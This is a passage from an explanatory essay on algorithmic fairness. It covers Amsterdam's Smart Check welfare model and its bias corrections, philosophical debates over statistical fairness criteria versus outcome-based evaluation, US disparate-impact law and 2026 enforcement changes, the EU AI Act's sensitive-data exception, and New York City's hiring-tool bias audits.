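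A committee of 15 can't speak with certainty for some 35,000 welfare recipients, and some applicants might have welcomed a system that promised fewer investigations. That is a reason to consult more recipients and applicants, but it doesn't show that officials understood their interests better than the committee did.

### How the city measured and corrected bias

In its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures for that first model show that conclusions about it depend heavily on the choice of measure.

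| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure, the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This differs from the third measure, the false positive rate. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by both of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last one. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants warranted investigation, and this difference makes the measures conflict, as it did in the COMPAS dispute.

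The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The designers reweighted the training data to correct the model. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the remaining cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

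The correction also substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It did the same to the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly on average. The city had corrected only for nationality, and that choice of group determined who benefited.

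### The pilot and its end

The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. According to the register, an enforcement officer checked the model's advice, and other staff investigated the case and made the final decision.

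The model flagged more people than the old process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. This is plausible because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction. Part of that change may have been due to chance, because there were so few applications.

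De Koning and others on the team wanted about a year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. An outcome-focused review would probably have led to the same decision, since the model caused more investigations without finding errors more reliably. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

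Stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times, according to the account that the Pulitzer Center republished. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, an unfinished city letter apparently from 2024, lists existing safeguards, such as a second person checking each decision. On the analysis that was to follow Smart Check, it contains only a note about possibly adding a reference.

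The Participation Council no longer exists. The city council repealed the ordinance it was based on, following a proposal from December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The rules for what appears to be its successor exclude former members of the old council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The proposal came within weeks of the end of the pilot, but this doesn't show that the two were connected.

Van der Vliet and other advocates had wanted the city to work on different problems, including benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and constant demands for paperwork. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

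The argument has since moved to national policy. In June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in its services, as Advalvas reported in *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026). Amnesty called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government the same month, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (2026). Such a ban would apply even in a city whose welfare recipients wanted the algorithm.

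## What are the moral arguments for outcomes and for rules?

One reason to ban risk profiling, even where the people profiled would welcome it, is that a government may not treat people in certain ways however good the results. Advocates of the outcome-focused approach tend to reject this reason. Their position can include three separate claims:

- Only its outcomes make a decision right or wrong.
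- Nobody should impose a fairness criterion without showing that it leads to better outcomes.
- People's preferences determine which outcomes are good.

A judge could accept the demand for justification and reject the rest. A judge who would never convict someone known to be innocent, whatever good it might do, does not think outcomes are all that matters. But the same judge may see equal false positive rates as a statistical target that nobody has a right to, and so ask what a court would gain by adopting it. The judge may also deny that preferences settle what is good, because people can adapt their preferences to having little.

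Most of the evidence against fairness criteria supports only the claim that using them requires justification. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish between valuing a criterion as an end in itself and adopting it as a means to fairer results. If the criterion leaves a disadvantaged group worse off, people who adopted it to help that group have a reason to drop it, even if they aren't consequentialists. People who value it as an end learn how much harm it does, but that evidence alone doesn't give them a reason to drop it.

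### What the criteria leave out

Card and Smith start from a formula. For a consequentialist, the best action is the one with the highest value of

Σ γ^t × E[v(s_t)].

Here s_t is the state of the world t years after the action, v is how good that state is, E is the expected value, and Σ adds these values over all future years. The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1. If γ is 1, a benefit in a century counts as much as one today, and if it is 0, only the immediate results count.

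The usual fairness criteria cover few of a policy's consequences. Blinding rules out policies regardless of their results. Demographic parity, error-rate parity and calibration depend on data about decisions or outcomes, but they cover only the people the algorithm assesses, and only immediate results, as if the discount factor γ were 0. None of these criteria counts, for example, the jobs a neighbourhood gains when a loan pays for a new business, or the wider damage when risky lending leads to a crisis like the one in subprime mortgages.

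Card and Smith also say that each criterion treats one statistical comparison as the only thing that matters morally. That claim is unfair to many people who use the criteria, because a bank that must satisfy demographic parity can still choose, from the policies that satisfy it, the one that does its customers the most good. The other omissions are real, and a bank would not learn of them from the criteria.

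Card and Smith admit that the alternative has serious difficulties. Officials have to predict the future to apply the formula, and they often don't know how good their predictions are. If the right action is whatever an official reasonably expects to be best, officials who understand the world poorly seem to escape blame. Applying the formula also requires deciding who counts, which might include the borrower's neighbours, the bank's employees, people not yet born, and animals. And if the formula simply adds up everyone's welfare, a very unequal society counts as no worse than an equal one with the same total.

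Any choice of discount factor (γ) is also open to objection. With γ at 0.95, a harm in 30 years counts for about a fifth as much as the same harm today, even though it will be just as severe. With γ at 1, guesses about the distant future could outweigh a known harm now. Card and Smith want decision-makers to consider future people, who can't speak for themselves, but would set a high standard for any policy that imposes a definite burden now for a possible gain later.

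They conclude that choosing v is a political act. They would consult many people to learn how opinions on it differ, but would not use the answers in a utilitarian calculation. They are also "highly skeptical" of using randomised experiments to find policies for complex social problems, where conditions change, the goals are unclear and participants may end up worse off. They make an exception for medicine, where most people agree on the aims and patients have established protections. The method in *Learning to Be Fair* relies on both stated preferences and continual experiments, so a consequentialist can reject fairness criteria and still have doubts about the method proposed to replace them.

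### The worst off and the powerful

Some measures of welfare give extra weight to the people who have least. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Hoda Heidari and colleagues turned this idea into a measure for algorithms in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018). They imagine a cautious person who is equally likely to become anyone the algorithm assesses. This person judges the algorithm by the average of b^α, where b is the benefit each individual gets and α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α means the person is more afraid of ending up badly off.

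Suppose one algorithm gives two people benefits of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The totals are 10 and 8. If α is one half, the measure adds the square roots of the benefits, and both algorithms score the same (1 + 3 and 2 + 2). A more cautious chooser would prefer 4 each, and someone who cared only about the total would prefer 1 and 9.

This measure never rises when one person loses and nobody gains, so unlike a parity rule, it can't reward levelling down. But it compares individuals without regard to their groups, so an algorithm could score well even if most of the people with low benefits were Black. A designer who objects to that would have to add a separate penalty.

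Kasy and Abebe argue more broadly in *Fairness, Equality, and Power* that common definitions of fairness accept any inequality that "merit" explains, consider only how the algorithm treats people, and overlook inequality within groups. For example, an insurer that learned to predict illness perfectly would have calibrated scores and no errors for any group. It could then charge sick customers far more than healthy ones, instead of spreading the cost across both. Inequality would rise, but calibration and error-rate parity would still hold.

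Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of the decision-maker, because they count only departures from maximum profit as bias. On such a definition, a lender is biased if it turns away profitable Black customers, but not if it turns away poor people because they are unprofitable. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. This argument also gives people who favour a single cut-off a reason for caution, because the bank's costs and benefits usually determine the cut-off in lending, whereas the patient's own determine it in diabetes screening.

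Kasy and Abebe also examine who has the power to decide what an algorithm should achieve. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council could influence which facts Smart Check used but could not stop the city from building it. A measure of welfare wouldn't reveal that problem, even if it gave priority to the worst off.

### What people are owed

Suppose a court could prevent more crime by detaining members of one racial group at a 20% risk and everyone else at 30%, perhaps because the stricter policy deters that group more than it would others. A consequentialist could object that the policy would cause resentment, or that the estimates are unreliable. Defenders of rules object more directly that two defendants who pose the same risk are owed the same decision, and that the court wrongs the one it treats more harshly even if total crime falls.

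The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a theory that could support this. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, so small gains to many people don't add up to outweigh a serious burden on one.

An agency could try to include such complaints in its utility function by giving discrimination a large negative weight. But it would then have to discriminate against one person whenever this stopped other officials from discriminating against two. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the equivalent view about rights, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Defenders of rules think each official must refrain from discriminating whatever other officials do, and a weight on total discrimination can't represent that requirement.

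Equal treatment in this sense supports a single cut-off, which usually produces unequal error rates. Defenders of error-rate parity must argue instead that harmless Black defendants are entitled to face no greater chance of detention than harmless white ones. The complaint is serious because neither group has done anything to deserve detention. The court can reply that it couldn't tell in advance who was harmless and that it applied the same standard to everyone. A defendant may answer that heavier policing produced the arrest record behind the score. That may well be true, but it is a complaint about the record, which equalising error rates would not change.

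Another argument for rules is that some classifications demean people, a view the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). What a classification means depends on its history. Seating pupils by race insults some of them even if all the seats are equally good, while seating them alphabetically does not. If a clinic's question about race implies that some patients are inferior, better predictions may not excuse it.

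But using race does not always demean people. Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that it can make an algorithm both fairer and more accurate. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and an algorithm that used race could take this into account. The argument from demeaning treatment therefore supports blinding only in some settings. It gives no direct support to error-rate parity, which doesn't restrict the facts an algorithm may use.

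### Rules that restrain officials

A rule can also protect people from officials. Officials who chose the weights in a utility function after seeing the results could probably find some that justified a policy they already wanted. Outsiders can check a fixed rule more easily, and people may trust an agency more if they know there are things it will never do.

Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept this argument. A rule consequentialist follows the set of rules that would lead to the best results overall, even when breaking one seems better in a particular case. Card and Smith report two reasons for this view: individuals are bad at working out the best action case by case, and rules improve coordination and incentives.

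The strength of such a defence depends on how many offices would abuse their freedom. In the earlier example of 100 clients who live near the courthouse and 100 who live far away, an office that allocated rides freely and honestly added 25 court appearances, and one that spent equally on both groups added 18.75. Suppose a share q of offices would give every ride to friends who would have come to court anyway, which adds no appearances, and that a rule of equal spending would stop them. Without the rule, the average office adds 25 × (1 − q) appearances, so the rule does better if q is above one quarter.

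This argument holds only if the rule prevents abuse. A requirement to spend equally on each group would not stop officials from favouring their friends within each group. To defend the rule, researchers would have to compare agencies with and without it to see whether officials behaved better. They would also need to know whether clients trusted the agency more, and whether that trust led more of them to come to court or see a doctor. A safeguard with fewer drawbacks might work as well, such as publishing the weights before anyone sees the results.

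### People, coins and rooms

Some philosophers doubt that the criteria measure fairness at all. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven of them on an imaginary algorithm that is plainly fair:

1. Each person receives a coin at random. Some coins are more likely than others to land heads, and a label on each coin gives its true chance.
2. Each person goes at random to room A or room B.
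3. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score. It predicts heads if the chance is above 50% and tails if it is below.
4. Everyone tosses their coin.

Hedden then supposes that each room has 20 people and that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People who toss heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
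| People predicted to toss heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that come true | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score of people who toss heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who toss tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. Nobody has treated anyone unfairly, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. Yet the algorithm violates demographic parity, predictive parity and both kinds of error-rate parity, and Hedden finds that it violates the remaining criteria too, except calibration. It satisfies calibration because a 75% coin lands heads three times in four in either room. He concludes that none of the criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness.

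The impossibility theorems apply only when groups have different base rates. In the coin example, half of the people in each room toss heads, so the base rates are equal, but a fair algorithm can still violate the criteria. This strengthens the 2018 argument by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the theorems mainly show conflicts between flawed criteria and don't establish a deeper limit on fair machine learning.

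Hedden's claim is about predictions, and someone could still use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision. He also considers only whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group, so it could still be unfair in other ways.

In a variation on the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. The only way to produce calibrated scores is to use the room, which violates blinding. Hedden suggests that this may be a real dilemma, but he would be inclined to drop blinding if one requirement had to go.

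### Does calibration survive?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) dispute the comparison in *People are not coins*. As Fleisher explains in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, they object that the coin algorithm reads each person's chance directly from a label, whereas most real algorithms infer it from what other people have done. Fleisher answers with a modified example in which a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same chance of heads, and the labels are based on past tosses of other coins from the batch. The algorithm now judges one person by other people's coins, and it still seems fair.

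This answer doesn't address a more important difference, which Hedden acknowledges. Race affects people's schooling, income and arrests, whereas being sent to a room doesn't affect anyone's coin. One fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that the criterion isn't always necessary for fairness. But it doesn't refute someone who requires equal error rates only between groups with a history of oppression.

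Calibration may not be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher imagines a city that wants to remove lead paint from homes. Missing a house could poison a child and treating one is cheap, so the city's system gives every house the highest score, 10. Black families' homes contain lead more often, so a 10 means a higher risk for them and the scores are not calibrated, but nobody has reason to complain. A defender of calibration could reply that this score is only a decision to treat every house, not an estimate of risk. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, considers the more ordinary case of hiring and argues that people don't normally think a lack of calibration there entails unfair bias.

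Calibration is attractive mainly because a score means the same thing for everyone, but people belong to several groups at once. Suppose that among people with a score of 50%, the outcome occurs in 40% of Black women and white men, and in 60% of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the score is calibrated by race and by sex but is off by 10 percentage points for each of the four groups.

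In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The coin algorithm satisfies it, since the average score and the base rate are 50% in both rooms, but the lead-paint system does not. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose another criterion, Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. That compatibility alone doesn't establish whether fairness requires Spanning.

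### What unequal error rates can show

Hellman gives error rates a smaller role. She argues that calibration helps people decide what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what they do. In one example, a family finds a bat in the house with their baby. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. The right action depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

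She objects to relying on calibration because it matters which way a score is wrong. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, but its errors mostly give men better grades than they deserve. It is hard to say that this exam is unfair to men. Well-prepared students of both sexes have the most reason to complain, because the exam fails to distinguish them from less prepared men.

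Hellman would compare the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups, because that ratio can reflect how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave one such weighting when he wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The tool seems to have applied a cautious standard to Black defendants and a lenient one to white defendants.

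A decision-maker who weighs mistakes identically for everyone can also produce unequal ratios. The ratios were 1.3 and 0.2 in the earlier example with accurate scores and a single cut-off, and they are 3 and 1 in the example with two rooms of coins. Hellman accepts that unequal ratios are not unfair in themselves, but she treats them as a sign that the data may be biased or that the algorithm may be compounding an earlier injustice. She thinks the most promising remedy is to make the algorithm more accurate.

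The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2021) that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness, since a court can achieve them by making its scores less accurate for one group. But according to Fleisher, Long mentions that a gap between groups' rates might be weak evidence of unfairness. Long and Hellman therefore agree that a gap is not an injustice in itself and disagree mainly about how strong a sign of injustice it is.

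How much a gap in error rates matters morally also depends on what happens to the people the algorithm selects. Castro, in *Just Machines* (2022), imagines a calibrated tool that predicts violence and wrongly flags harmless men more often than harmless women, but is used only to offer anger counselling. Men who don't need the counselling can refuse it, so their higher false positive rate seems to do no harm. If a court instead used the tool for bail and equalised the false positive rates by detaining women at a lower level of risk than men, some women would go to jail because men are more often violent.

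Castro makes a similar argument about counterfactual fairness. Suppose an employer tests applicants' Spanish for an internship that requires it, and everyone has had the chance to study the language. An applicant who never studied it fails, but might have passed if they had been Hispanic. The test violates counterfactual fairness, but few people would call it unfair.

Castro's explanation is that all these criteria check only whether a system applies its rule impartially. A court can impartially apply a rule of detaining everyone who is likely to be rearrested, but the rule itself is unfair if the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. Castro still thinks the criteria can help investigators. He takes unequal false positive rates in a calibrated tool as evidence of an underlying inequality between the groups. The coin example shows that this inference can fail, since the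 two rooms have equal base rates.

### Evidence and constraints

Fleisher argues that the criteria are best understood as possible evidence of unfairness. Fingerprints on a knife are evidence against a suspect, although a murderer can wear gloves and someone can steal an innocent person's knife. A gap in error rates can likewise be evidence of unfairness in one case and not in another, depending on what else investigators know. If a school pays pupils to stay in school and deliberately selects more Black pupils to redress past injustice, its false positive rate will be higher for Black pupils. Fleisher thinks the gap no longer suggests unfairness once investigators learn the reason, though people who object to affirmative action will disagree.

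On this account, investigators should ask what results they would expect from a fair system. When base rates differ, they should usually expect unequal false positive rates, so the gap in COMPAS adds little to the evidence from the base rates. Fleisher, however, thinks that a fair justice system would have roughly equal false positive rates, and that the gap outweighs the evidence of fairness from calibration. His view is plausible as a judgement about policing and poverty, but much less plausible as a judgement about the software.

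A difference in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but such evidence is a poor basis for a constraint on the model. A court could raise white defendants' scores until their false positive rate matched that of Black defendants. The evidence would disappear, but no Black defendant would be better off. Fleisher calls this kind of change "news management". Hellman's argument therefore supports investigating when error rates differ, but gives no reason to require them to be equal.

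The coin example shows that violating one of these criteria is not always unfair, but a rule consequentialist can support a criterion without claiming otherwise. A speed limit may be a good law because it is easy to enforce, even though a careful driver can exceed it without endangering anyone. A legislature could likewise defend equal error rates as a crude check on officials if it had evidence that the check did more good than harm. The coin example also doesn't refute the argument that some classifications demean people, because that argument concerns the facts an algorithm uses, while the example concerns only the statistics of its results.

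Hedden accepts that an agency can have good reason to change a fair algorithm if its use harms a disadvantaged group, although he would rather change something else where possible. For example, a city that wants less traffic and less inequality could charge everyone for driving at rush hour and cut taxes for people on low incomes. A company that sells risk scores can't change the tax system or tell courts how to use its product, so changing the algorithm may be the best it can do. Even then, Hedden thinks it highly unlikely that the company should aim simply to satisfy a statistical criterion.

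## Can courts and auditors judge algorithms by their outcomes?

A legislature could accept that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves and still ban them, because an inspector can check error rates. It is harder to judge whether a policy has led to good results, because someone has to estimate what other policies would have done and decide how much each result matters. American discrimination law includes both rules that restrict the reasons for a decision and rules that concern its effects.

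### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another, without a good enough reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers both.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply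 the motivation".

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
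3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The ban on disparate treatment resembles blinding, but it also depends on motive. The bank that scored everyone by postcode in order to refuse Black applicants would be guilty of disparate treatment even though it never used race as an input. Disparate impact resembles demographic parity only at the first step, because an employer with unequal selection rates can keep its test if it has a good enough reason. The law therefore considers consequences but bans only unjustified ones, and it doesn't require anyone to choose the policy with the best results.

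### When a better policy is illegal

The utility function for court rides penalises unequal spending between groups. If the groups are races, the public defender's office will sometimes give a client a ride that it would have refused an otherwise identical client of another race. A government body that does this must pass strict scrutiny by proving that it has a compelling reason and uses race no more than necessary. A survey showing public support for the policy would probably not be enough.

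In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to the admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which counted race as one factor, and ruled against both universities. The universities argued that diverse classes train future leaders and improve debate. The Court answered that judges can't measure such goals or tell when a university has reached them. It also objected that places are limited, so favouring some applicants by race disadvantages others. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if they judge each applicant as an individual.

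An agency that uses the outcome-focused method could answer the first objection, because it states its goals in numbers, such as the number of court appearances. The second is harder, because money spent on one client's ride can't be spent on another's. The Court has also accepted very few reasons as compelling, chiefly remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law and preventing violence in prisons.

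The law is less settled for medical risk scores that use race to improve patients' decisions. The 2023 case did not concern medicine, and a more accurate diabetes score does not take a test away from anyone. But most hospitals receive federal money, so Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids them to discriminate by race. Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the law does not forbid every use of race in an algorithm, though she wrote before the 2023 ruling.

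Courts are more tolerant of distinctions by sex than by race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the objection, partly because considering sex made the scores more accurate.

### Income and geography in place of race

An agency can avoid classifying people by race by using a neutral trait that differs between racial groups. The public defender's office could penalise unequal spending between clients who live near the courthouse and clients who live far away. Vietnamese clients would benefit on average, because more of them live far away. But some of the money would go to white clients who live far away, and Vietnamese clients who live nearby would gain nothing.

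Substitutes for race are usually less efficient than race itself. Suppose a college wants to admit more members of a disadvantaged racial group and can favour applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Half of the applicants it would add belong to the group, as do one in ten of those it would turn away. Reassigning 50 places adds 25 members of the group and removes 5, a net gain of 20. If the college could consider race, it could achieve the same gain by reassigning 20 places, and would turn away 20 applicants with better scores instead of 50. A college that also wants more poor students may think the neighbourhood policy worthwhile.

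Lawyers disagree about whether an agency may choose a neutral policy because of its racial effects. Hellman defends the practice in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024). The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral policy adopted to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses.

The question reached the courts after Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year, so the question remained unsettled nationally.

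### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and instructs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations that allow them.

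The Justice Department published the repeal of its Title VI provisions that December. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

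The Title VI repeals matter for algorithms such as the one that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private citizens have not been able to sue under Title VI over disparate impact, so only the government could enforce the repealed regulations.

Workers are in a stronger position. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its opinion of 9 June 2026 that the government's guidelines on disparate impact at work are unconstitutional, but workers can still bring their own cases under Title VII, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact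 Liability* calls the opinion erroneous and says it can't change existing law.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that disparate impact liability pushes employers towards racial quotas. Nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its decisions by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated by race when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

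To avoid this, the Office of Legal Counsel would treat a disparity only as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests and background checks would count as job-related unless a worker proved otherwise.

This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

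Fleisher also treats disparities as evidence, but of unfairness in general, including unintended unfairness. This matters for algorithms because they can cause serious harm by accident. The hospital's algorithm could underestimate Black patients' needs without anyone disliking those patients, and predicting costs is a rational way to control spending, so a test of intent would probably miss the harm.

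The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has begun to follow the opinion. In October 2026 it withdrew its 2012 guidance on when employers may reject people with criminal records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's weaker lending rules have filed at least two lawsuits against them, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

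### Sensitive data in Europe

European law bans indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. A defendant must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This standard is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's. But an auditor can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and European data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin, health or religion.

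The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for developers who needed the data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

An organisation may process sensitive data under the exception only if it can't find and correct bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. According to the National Law Review, European data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the exception to remain narrow. The extension doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

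Some of these conditions could hinder auditors. The organisation is not allowed to give other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out sharing them with an outside auditor under this exception. Early deletion could also make it hard to track how decisions affect people over several years. The exception covers only detecting and correcting bias, so a doctor who wanted to use ethnicity in a diabetes score would need another legal basis. Sex and nationality are not on the list of sensitive data, so a city can compare those groups, as Amsterdam did, without relying on the exception.

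In the United States, by contrast, the EEOC has voted to propose ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. New York City's law on hiring algorithms uses the racial and sex categories from those reports.

### New York City's bias audits

An outsider can calculate some measures of fairness from a simple table, while others require much more information.

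| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the tool select groups at equal rates? | The number of applicants and selections in each group |
| Are error rates equal? | Also the true outcome for everyone, including people the employer rejected |
| Would another policy be better? | Estimates of what each policy would cause, its costs, and agreed weights for the results |

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on the first kind of measure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit reports each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have long treated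 a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audit results. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced old results with new ones at the same web address.

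Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, takes its title from this problem. In the 13 audit reports they collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. These ratios may not represent hiring in general, because employers with worse results had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

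Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. It also rejects 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate was 45 out of 120, or 0.75 times the men's. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many tools could violate the four-fifths rule.

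When a tool scores applicants, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the cut-off the employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top ten applicants might still see nine men and one woman.

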